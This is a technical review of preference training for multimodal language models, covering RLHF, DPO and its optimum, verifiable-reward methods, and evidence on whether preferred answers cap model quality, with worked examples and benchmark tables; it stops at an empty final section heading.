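# Limits of preference training for multimodal models: answer quality, forgetting and generalisation

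## How multimodal models are trained on preferences

A multimodal model is a language model joined to an encoder for images, video or sound. It can, for example, take a question about a picture and answer in text. Developers start with an existing language model and encoder, teach the language model to use the encoder's output, and then train it on several hundred thousand example questions and answers. Many finish with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, with one answer marked as better. The original purpose of preference training in multimodal models, and still the most common, is to reduce hallucination, meaning statements that the image does not support.

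Preference training usually uses far less data than earlier training stages, and researchers have suspected that it has three limits. The model may become no better than the preferred answers it is shown. Training on a small set of comparisons may make the model forget part of what it learned in the larger stages. Making one kind of answer more likely may also narrow what the model can do on tasks it was not trained on. Whether to expect these limits depends a good deal on how the model is trained.

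### The parts of the model and the stages of its training

*A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) divides the typical model into an encoder, a language model and a connector between them. The encoder turns an image into a grid of numerical features. Developers rarely train an encoder from scratch, and often use the one from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The language model writes the answer. The connector converts image features into a form the language model can process, and is by far the smallest part. In Alibaba's Qwen-VL, it has about 0.08 billion parameters, compared with 1.9 billion in the encoder and 7.7 billion in the language model.

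LLaVA, an academic model that many preference experiments start from, has nearly the simplest possible connector. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the encoder $g$ maps an image $X_v$ to features $Z_v = g(X_v)$, and a single matrix $W$ maps those to $H_v = W Z_v$, vectors of the same width as the language model's word embeddings. The language model thus receives the image as extra tokens alongside the words of the question. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023), replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and uses a higher-resolution image encoder. Its language model is Vicuna, an open chat model with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

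LLaVA-1.5 is trained in two stages, first on 558,000 image-text pairs and then on 665,000 instruction examples. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of tutorial notes, explains that the LLaVA scheme updates only the connector in the captioning stage, then updates the connector and the language model together in the instruction stage. The language model's weights therefore first change during instruction tuning, so any loss of its older abilities can begin there, before preference training starts.

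Of the 665,000 examples, about 158,000 are conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about images. Most of the rest come from academic datasets in which the model must give a short answer, pick a multiple-choice letter, read text off a book cover or locate an object. Another 40,000 are ordinary chat conversations without images. The model trains on the full set once, which takes about 20 hours on eight A100 processors.

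Most published preference sets are much smaller than LLaVA-1.5's instruction set. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists RLHF-V, with 1,400 human-corrected examples (a later release has about 5,700), and MM-RLHF, with 120,000 human-ranked pairs. These are roughly 0.2% and 18% of the size of LLaVA-1.5's set. But the paper also lists CLIP-DPO, with 750,000 examples, and MMPR, with 3.25 million, both labelled automatically. Preference sets are therefore usually small in practice, but the method doesn't require them to be. The number of examples also doesn't measure how much a training stage teaches. When Liu and colleagues discarded a random half of their instruction data, the model kept more than 98% of its performance.

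### What a preference pair contains

Liu and colleagues compare two replies that would make a good preference pair, though they did not use them as one. The user shows the model a photograph of a beach with palm trees and a city skyline, asks what is happening in the desert, and tells the model to point out any factual error in the question. The original LLaVA describes the beach and the people watching the sunset, but then says the scene is set in a desert. LLaVA-1.5 answers that there are no deserts in the image. Anyone looking at the photograph would mark LLaVA-1.5's reply as preferred and the original LLaVA's as rejected.

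*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) uses $x$ for the input, which combines the image and the question, $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The judge may be a person, a stronger model or a fixed rule. The preference pair records only the order of the two answers, not how much better the preferred one is or whether it is good at all. Both answers may contain errors, and the preferred one may simply contain fewer.

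### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model that scores answers, then trains the multimodal model to write answers with high scores.

The reward model rests on an assumption about how judges choose, the Bradley-Terry model. Every answer has a hidden score $r$, and the chance that a judge picks answer $y_1$ over answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

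$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The reward model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 0.73 probability of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all pairs, where $r$ is the score, $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. LLaVA-RLHF, the first multimodal system of this kind, used 10,000 human comparisons to train its reward model.

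In the second step the model, written $\pi_\theta$, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The distance is the KL divergence,

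$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Raising an answer to a given probability produces a much larger divergence if the reference model would almost never write that answer. Suppose only two answers are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. If the reference model had given the favoured answer a probability of 0.001, raising it to 0.9 would produce a divergence of 5.89, sixteen times as large.

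*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was fitted on, so a model that moves far from those answers can get high scores for bad text. Second, the penalty keeps answers varied, where otherwise the model might collapse onto a single high-scoring reply. The standard objective is therefore already designed to limit both drift and loss of variety, though how well it does so is a separate question.

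### Direct preference optimisation

*Dynamics Aware Preference Optimization for Vision Language Models* (2026) describes RLHF pipelines as notoriously unstable and says they require generating new answers throughout training, a separate reward model and careful tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues developed on text-only models, starts from the same objective but doesn't need the reward model or the new answers.

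The derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model is thus the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns the formula inside out, so that the reward appears in terms of the model:

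$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is practically impossible to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same input, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the model, the reference model and the pairs:

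$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

For a multimodal model the only change is that $x$ includes the image.

Partway through training with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability of the preferred answer in one pair might have risen by 2 compared with the reference model, making that answer about 7.4 times as likely, while the log-probability of the rejected answer might have fallen by 3, making it about 20 times less likely. The margin inside the sigmoid is then $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5$. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$. This is lower than the loss of 0.69 at the start of training, when the model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and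 the sigmoid is 0.5.

The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Its weight is $\beta$ times one minus the sigmoid, so a pair has less effect on training as its margin widens. In the example, the weight has dropped from 0.05 to 0.038. Because the loss depends only on the margin, log-probability changes of −1 for the preferred answer and −6 for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.47, even though the preferred answer had become less likely.

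RLHF and DPO share a derivation but differ in practice. RLHF trains on answers the model has just written, while standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. Amirloo and colleagues point out that other models wrote most of the answers in the published datasets. Even when the pairs come from the model itself, they become less representative of its answers as it changes. Online DPO is a compromise in which the model writes new candidate answers during training, a judge picks the better and the worse, and the DPO loss updates the model on that pair.

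### Verifiable rewards, and what current models use

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not use preference comparisons. The model writes several answers to a question with a known solution, and a rule scores them, for instance 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) describe in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of four are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, again with a KL penalty. This works for geometry problems or for locating an object, but not for "describe this photograph",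 because no rule can mark the answer.

| | RLHF | DPO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers used in training | The model's own, newly written | A fixed set of pairs, often from other models | The model's own, newly written |
| Source of the signal | A reward model fitted to comparisons | The comparisons themselves | A rule applied to each answer |
| Tie to the reference model | KL penalty | Probability ratios inside the loss | KL penalty, in the GRPO version above |

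In early 2025, Yu and colleagues wrote that leading multimodal models had rarely gone through rigorous preference training and typically stopped at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. That has changed. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL has a DPO phase on image-text and text-only data, and Meta's Llama 4, according to Nguyen and colleagues, combines reinforcement learning with DPO. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports that the field is increasingly turning to reinforcement learning after SFT. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), An, Lu and colleagues describe a pipeline that follows SFT with reinforcement learning and then on-policy distillation, in which the model writes answers and a teacher model's probabilities are used to correct them.

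*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open multimodal model that handles images but finishes its training on text alone. Both versions go through reinforcement learning first and preference training afterwards. The 8-billion-parameter version uses only online DPO for preference training, while the 70-billion-parameter version uses offline DPO and then online DPO. The prompts in both DPO stages are text-only and cover reasoning, code, chat, mathematics and safety.

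### What the benchmarks measure

POPE tests for invented objects with yes/no questions, such as whether there is a dog in the picture. It chooses the absent objects in three ways: at random, from objects common in the dataset, and from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model confirms. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters scores 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 on the three subsets, in that order. Each answer is only one word, so POPE gives little information about what a model invents in a long description.

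AMBER covers that gap by having the model describe an image freely and comparing the description with a list of what the image contains. Its hallucination rate is the share of descriptions that contain at least one invented item. Its coverage is the share of the listed objects that the description mentions. A model can lower its hallucination rate just by writing less, so a fall in the rate reported without coverage does not show that the model describes images better.

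MMBench measures general visual ability, such as recognition, spatial relations and reasoning, through multiple-choice questions. It repeats each question with the options in a different order and gives credit only if the model picks the right option every time, which removes most of the reward for guessing. MT-Bench consists of two-turn chat questions without images, and a strong language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. It can show whether training on images has harmed the underlying language model. *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models* (2024) reports MT-Bench scores of 6.57 for Vicuna and 5.99 for LLaVA, which is Vicuna after visual training.

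### The suspected limits as testable claims

The ceiling claim is that preference training cannot teach a model to write better answers than the preferred answers in its training set. The claim would be refuted if the same judge scored the trained model's answers higher than the preferred answers to comparable questions. Surveys tend to make a weaker claim. Nguyen and colleagues write that the judging model's biases and imperfections limit machine-ranked data, and Yu and colleagues attribute the low quality of self-generated pairs to the weaknesses of the models that generate them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds that when both answers come from the model under training, both may contain the same hallucination.

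*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves, for text-only models, that training purely on comparisons can leave a model significantly worse than it could have been, even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons collected during training. This limit comes from the format, since a comparison only ranks answers. Better preferred answers would not remove it, so the theorem does not prove the ceiling claim.

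The forgetting claim is that, on abilities learned in earlier stages, a model scores lower after preference training than immediately before it. LLaVA's loss on MT-Bench is not evidence for this claim, because it arose during visual instruction tuning. Most statements of the claim concern text-only models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through later training, among the technical limits of reinforcement learning. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports "capability forgetting" in a production chat model and attributes it to the difference between the SFT and RLHF data. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) argues from theory and experiment that when the two stages run in sequence, the model gradually loses the effects of the first.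 For multimodal models, *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) attributes forgetting mostly to SFT and holds that reinforcement learning preserves general reasoning better. It is unclear whether DPO is closer to SFT or RLHF in this respect, since it trains on fixed answers as SFT does but stays tied to a reference model as RLHF does.

The narrowing claim is that preference training makes a model worse, or its answers less varied, on tasks the preference set does not cover. A model could lose variety without losing accuracy, so the two are measured separately. The claim also covers emergent abilities, which here means abilities that appear without any training examples of the task. For example, all of LLaVA-1.5's visual instructions were in English, yet the 13-billion-parameter version answered 63.6% of the Chinese MMBench questions correctly. Training on an English preference set could damage that ability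 without lowering the model's scores on any English benchmark.

Papers disagree about whether preference training helps models generalise. Of two papers on text-only models, *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) argues that RLHF can create rigid links from prompt to response that make it harder for a model to combine what it knows, while *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports good generalisation to new prompts and languages but less varied output. Among the multimodal surveys, Nguyen and colleagues warn that models can overfit to their preference data and do poorly elsewhere, whereas Yu and colleagues argue that SFT is the stage that encourages memorising and that preference training is crucial for generalising to unseen domains.

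## Whether the preferred answer sets a ceiling on the trained model

Two papers from the summer of 2025 give nearly opposite advice about preferred answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred answers largely determines how good the trained model becomes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model can improve by training on pairs in which even the preferred answer is no better than what the model would have written itself. Both papers cover only text models and run their main experiments on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that has had SFT but no preference training.

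### The optimum of the DPO loss

The theoretical case for a ceiling starts with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. For one prompt $x$, let $\pi_+(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of preferred answers in the dataset and $\pi_-(y \mid x)$ the distribution of rejected ones. If each pair combines independent draws from the two, Pan and colleagues show that the loss is lowest at

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_+(y \mid x)}{\pi_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

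Each answer starts with its probability under the reference model. Training raises that probability if the answer is more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones, and lowers it if it is less common. A smaller $\beta$ makes the change larger.

The formula follows from comparing two answers at a time. Among the pairs that contain both $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ is the preferred one are $\pi_+(a)\,\pi_-(b)$ to $\pi_+(b)\,\pi_-(a)$. The loss is lowest when the margin inside the sigmoid equals the logarithm of those odds:

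$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_+(a)}{\pi_-(a)} - \log \frac{\pi_+(b)}{\pi_-(b)}.$$

Dividing by $\beta$ and removing the logarithms gives the result. The argument doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model, so it also applies to datasets whose judges don't fit it.

### An example with three kinds of answer

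Suppose a model's descriptions of a photograph are accurate, partly wrong or hallucinated, and the reference model produces these with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The rejected answers come from the reference model, so they have the same shares. Among the preferred answers, the shares are 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15. The ratios of preferred to rejected shares are then 2, 0.9 and 0.5.

With $\beta = 1$, the rejected distribution and the reference model cancel, and the trained model reproduces the preferred answers exactly. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ squares the ratios. The accurate answer then gets a weight of $0.2 \times 2^2 = 0.8$, the partly wrong one $0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 0.405$ and the hallucinated one $0.3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.075$. The weights add up to 1.28, so the accurate answer has a probability of $0.8 / 1.28$, or about 0.63. The last column below scores an accurate answer as 1, a partly wrong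 one as 0.5 and a hallucinated one as 0.

| | Accurate | Partly wrong | Hallucinated | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Preferred answers | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Trained model, $\beta = 2$ | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Trained model, $\beta = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Trained model, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
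| Trained model, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

Pan and colleagues use the $\beta = 1$ case to argue that it is unreasonable to expect a model much better than its preferred answers. But they note that developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, and at those values their formula predicts a model whose answers are, on average, far better than the preferred ones. This holds as long as the preferred answers contain more good answers than the rejected ones do, because the optimum amplifies that difference.

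Training exaggerates flaws in the same way. If a habit such as a long preamble is 1.2 times as common among preferred answers as among rejected ones, its weight grows about sixfold at $\beta = 0.1$.

The formula does limit the range of answers. Suppose a fourth kind of description also correctly reads a blurred sign in the background. If the reference model gives it a probability of zero, the trained model does too, because the formula multiplies by that probability. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. An answer that starts at one in a million, with the same ratio of 2 as the accurate answer, ends at about five in a million when $\beta = 0.1$. It would need a much larger ratio to become common.

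### When DPO comes close to supervised fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues also analyse a version of DPO in which the preferred answers stay fixed while the model writes new rejected answers throughout training. They prove that for small $\beta$ the gradient is approximately that of SFT on the preferred answers plus a small KL penalty.

When $\beta$ is small, the weight on every pair is close to $\beta/2$, whatever the answers are. The gradient then pushes the model towards the preferred answers and away from the rejected ones with equal weight. If the rejected answers come from the current model, the push away from them averages to zero because the model's probabilities must sum to one, so on average the model only learns to imitate the preferred answers.

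This version does have a ceiling. Putting the trained model in place of $\pi_-$ in the formula and solving gives

$$\pi_\theta \;\propto\; \pi_+^{\,1/(1+\beta)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)},$$

which is a compromise between the preferred answers and the reference model. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$, the accurate answer now ends at 0.38, compared with 0.999 when the rejected answers stay fixed, and no value of $\beta$ can take it above 0.40. So with identical preferred answers, the ceiling can appear or disappear depending on where the rejected ones come from. (Online DPO in the usual sense is a different case, because there the model writes the preferred answers too, and they can improve as it does.)

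The experimental results are consistent with the approximation. After this version of DPO on pairs built from prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, Tülu scored 37.6 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. After continued SFT on the preferred answers from the same pairs, it scored 35.8. With the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the scores were 19.0 for DPO and 18.7 for SFT. On four other benchmarks, the scores differed by less than 1 point.

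### Where real networks break the assumptions

Pan and colleagues also prove that gradient descent on the DPO loss does not change the probability of an answer that appears in no preference pair. A good answer missing from the dataset therefore gets no direct training signal.

The proof treats the probability of each answer as a separate quantity that training can adjust independently. In a real network, every answer depends on the same parameters, so training a model not to invent a dog in one photograph also changes what it writes about other photographs. If the theorem held literally for networks, preference training could have no effect on any new question, since the answers to new questions are never in the dataset. The theorem is better read as a statement about the data, which contain no evidence in favour of an absent answer, although training may still make the network more or less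 likely to give that answer.

The assumption of independent draws is also doubtful, because in many datasets several models answer the same question and a judge picks the better and the worse answer. If the judge never makes a mistake, an accurate answer always beats a partly wrong one, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between their probabilities grows. Training then has no optimum to settle at, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice, developers stop after a set number of steps, often a single pass through the data, and the model ends up short of the formula's prediction.

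Almost every paragraph-length answer in a dataset appears only once, as either a preferred or a rejected answer, so the ratio $\pi_+/\pi_-$ can't be measured for individual answers. A network can still learn which features, such as naming only visible objects, are more common among preferred answers.

### The effect of better preferred answers

Pan and colleagues' experiments don't depend on these assumptions. For each prompt, they collected five answers and used a separate reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained Tülu on different combinations of these answers and evaluated the resulting models mainly with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judge compares each answer with a baseline model's. The score is how often the trained model wins, corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

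Before preference training, Tülu scored 12.7. With UltraFeedback prompts and the worst answer always rejected, training raised the score to 25.8 when the low-ranked answer was preferred and to 36.5 when the best answer was preferred. With the best answer always preferred, changing the rejected answer from the high-ranked one to the worst raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5.

Improving the preferred answers also tends to widen the gap between them and the rejected answers, so Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of answer quality from that of the gap. They built some datasets that differed in the quality of the preferred answers but had almost the same gap, and others with identical preferred answers but different gaps.

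| What changed between two datasets | Reward-model score | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better preferred answers, gap about 3.5 | Preferred: −5.15 to −2.98 | 24.3 to 33.0 (+8.7) |
| Better preferred answers, gap about 1.4 | Preferred: −6.59 to −3.56 | 21.3 to 28.4 (+7.1) |
| Wider gap, identical preferred answers | Gap: 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 (+1.4) |
| Wider gap, identical preferred answers | Gap: 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 (+0.8) |

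The changes in quality and in gap were similar in size on the reward model's scale, so the comparison is reasonably fair. On this benchmark, improving the preferred answers clearly matters more than making the rejected ones worse.

In these experiments, models trained on better answers did better, and even the poorest dataset raised the score from 12.7 to 21.3. Pan and colleagues describe the preferred answer as "effectively setting a knowledge ceiling", but the experiments don't test this because they don't compare the trained model's answers with the preferred answers.

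The rejected answers mattered too. When Pan and colleagues kept the average quality of the preferred answers the same and mixed in 10% of data with rejected answers from Tülu itself, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a bigger gain than either of the wider gaps produced.

### Learning from answers worse than the model's own

Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public leaderboard, then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what remained. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as expected from imitating weaker models. DPO on the same preferred answers, each paired with a worse one, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

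DPO's gain of 0.6 points is small, but it scored 8.4 points higher than SFT with the same preferred answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 57.8, showed the same pattern, falling to 54.0 with SFT and rising to 59.0 with DPO.

In a cleaner test, the preferred answers were Llama-3.1-8B's own, so they could not be better than what it already wrote. The rejected answers came from the 3-billion-parameter model. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. DPO with the labels reversed also lowered it, to 63.2, so the gain probably depended on which answers were preferred.

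Geng and colleagues then tested the idea at full scale. Tülu's developers had built their preference data from the answers of much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B for every preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B for every rejected one, without a judge. Training on the new data raised Tülu's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original data raised it to 63.0. On average, GPT-4o rated the preferred answers 3.98 out of 5 in the new dataset and 4.44 in the original.

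The average hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tülu before | Qwen 2.5 3B | Tülu after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |

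On GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2, Tülu overtook Qwen, the model that wrote its preferred answers, and on IFEval, where it was already ahead, it doubled its lead. It only matched Qwen on MMLU and stayed about 20 points behind on MATH. Qwen was already stronger on some of these tests, so part of the improvement may come from learning from a better model. That explanation works less well for a second dataset, whose preferred answers came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model that averages only 45.8. Tülu's average still rose to 59.3, and its GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 79.8, although Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 66.2 on that test.

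For text-only models, these results refute the strict form of the ceiling claim. A model can improve through training and score higher than the source of its preferred answers on the same benchmark.

The most extreme case is an experiment in which Geng and colleagues counted the sections with bold headings in each answer. Llama-3.2-3B started at an average of 5.9. SFT on answers with three sections reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO on pairs where both answers had three sections barely changed the average, which ended at 6.1.

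No answer in that training set had more than three sections, so a network can learn to write answers unlike any in its data. But readers wouldn't want 81 headings. The model learned to add sections and had no evidence about where to stop, and the formula behaves the same way at small $\beta$. Going past the preferred answers is an improvement if more of the same quality is always better. That is probably true of correct arithmetic, but not of headings or the amount of detail in a description.

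### Why the difference between two weak models can help

Geng and colleagues give a proof for a much simpler case, logistic regression, in which each model is a direction $\theta$ in $d$-dimensional space. The model labels a point according to which side of the plane perpendicular to $\theta$ it lies on. One direction, $\theta^*$, labels every point correctly. A model's accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

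A student with cosine $\alpha_0$ trains to prefer the labels of a stronger teacher, $\theta_+$, over those of a weaker one, $\theta_-$. On average, each step moves the student along the difference between the two:

$$v = \frac{\theta_+}{\lVert\theta_+\rVert} - \frac{\theta_-}{\lVert\theta_-\rVert}.$$

Imitating either teacher alone could pull a better student in the wrong direction. The difference $v$ always points partly towards $\theta^*$, because the stronger teacher is closer to it. The student improves at first if

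$$\kappa = (\alpha_+ - \alpha_-)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, e > 0,$$

where $e$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own error. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so $e$ is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student that is 80% accurate, with teachers at 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student.

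The proof guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If all the errors in this example are exactly unrelated, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. If training then continues indefinitely, the student ends up pointing along $v$ and its accuracy falls to about 57%. The argument explains how weak pairs can help and why training on them for too long should do harm, but it doesn't explain a gain of 6 points. It also relies on the errors being unrelated, a strong assumption about language models trained on much the same text.

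### Where the gains stop

Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Better preferred answers also helped, but only until they were about as good as Tülu's own. SFT helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, but performance then kept improving as that model got stronger.

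Tülu became worse than before training when it was trained to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter model over those from a 32-billion or 14-billion-parameter model. During this training, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell, which is known as likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because the model then learns to avoid good answers. If so, training on excellent preferred answers can harm the model when the rejected ones are nearly as good.

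Later work on text-only models supports the basic finding but adds more exceptions. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open reasoning model that got worse with further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B. Its developers instead used DPO, pairing answers from Qwen3 32B with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 67.8 to 75.1, while MATH fell from 94.4 to 92.4. This shows that DPO can produce gains from answers that no longer help through SFT, although the preferred answers here came from a strong model and were not weak data.

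In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model using solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model as the preferred answers and solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones. SFT on the preferred solutions made the model worse, while DPO helped about as much as it did with verified solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. They also tried all four combinations of right and wrong final answers, using solutions from a single model. Each combination raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, and there was a small gain even when wrong solutions were preferred to right ones. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, but the gain from reversed labels could also mean that some of the benefit has little to do with which answer is better.

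Training on pairs of weak answers does not always help. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter version lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several facts. Across the paper's datasets, only about a fifth of the pairs contained one right and one wrong answer. In most of the others both were wrong, so the final answers did not show whether the larger model had done better.

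*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), presents the most serious challenge. They took a preference dataset with answers from many models, ranked by a language model, and replaced the answers with those from a single pair of models, one larger and one smaller. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.80 points over four benchmarks when trained on the original data, but lost 0.14 when trained on the single-pair versions. Models from other families, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse when trained on single-pair data.

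Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in style as well as quality. If the larger model uses some feature in a share $p_+$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_-$, a rule that looks only at that feature picks the preferred answer with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_+ - p_- \rvert.$$

If the shares are 80% and 30%, for example, the rule is right 75% of the time without considering quality. Collecting more data doesn't help, because every pair has the same bias. In one set of mathematics answers, Curci and colleagues could separate preferred from rejected answers perfectly by formatting alone. When they drew the answers from nine models, still without a judge, three of the four models they trained did better than on single pairs, although all four remained well below the results with judged data.

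This kind of bias is a consistent difference in style, so it doesn't average out the way random labelling mistakes do. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that random mistakes do little harm when there are plenty of pairs and the two kinds of answer are easy to tell apart.

The result is also hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' account. Some of the single-pair datasets used preferred answers from 32-billion-parameter models, which were far better than anything a 1-billion-parameter model could write. If the quality of the preferred answers decided the outcome, those datasets should have worked well.

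### How the two main papers fit together

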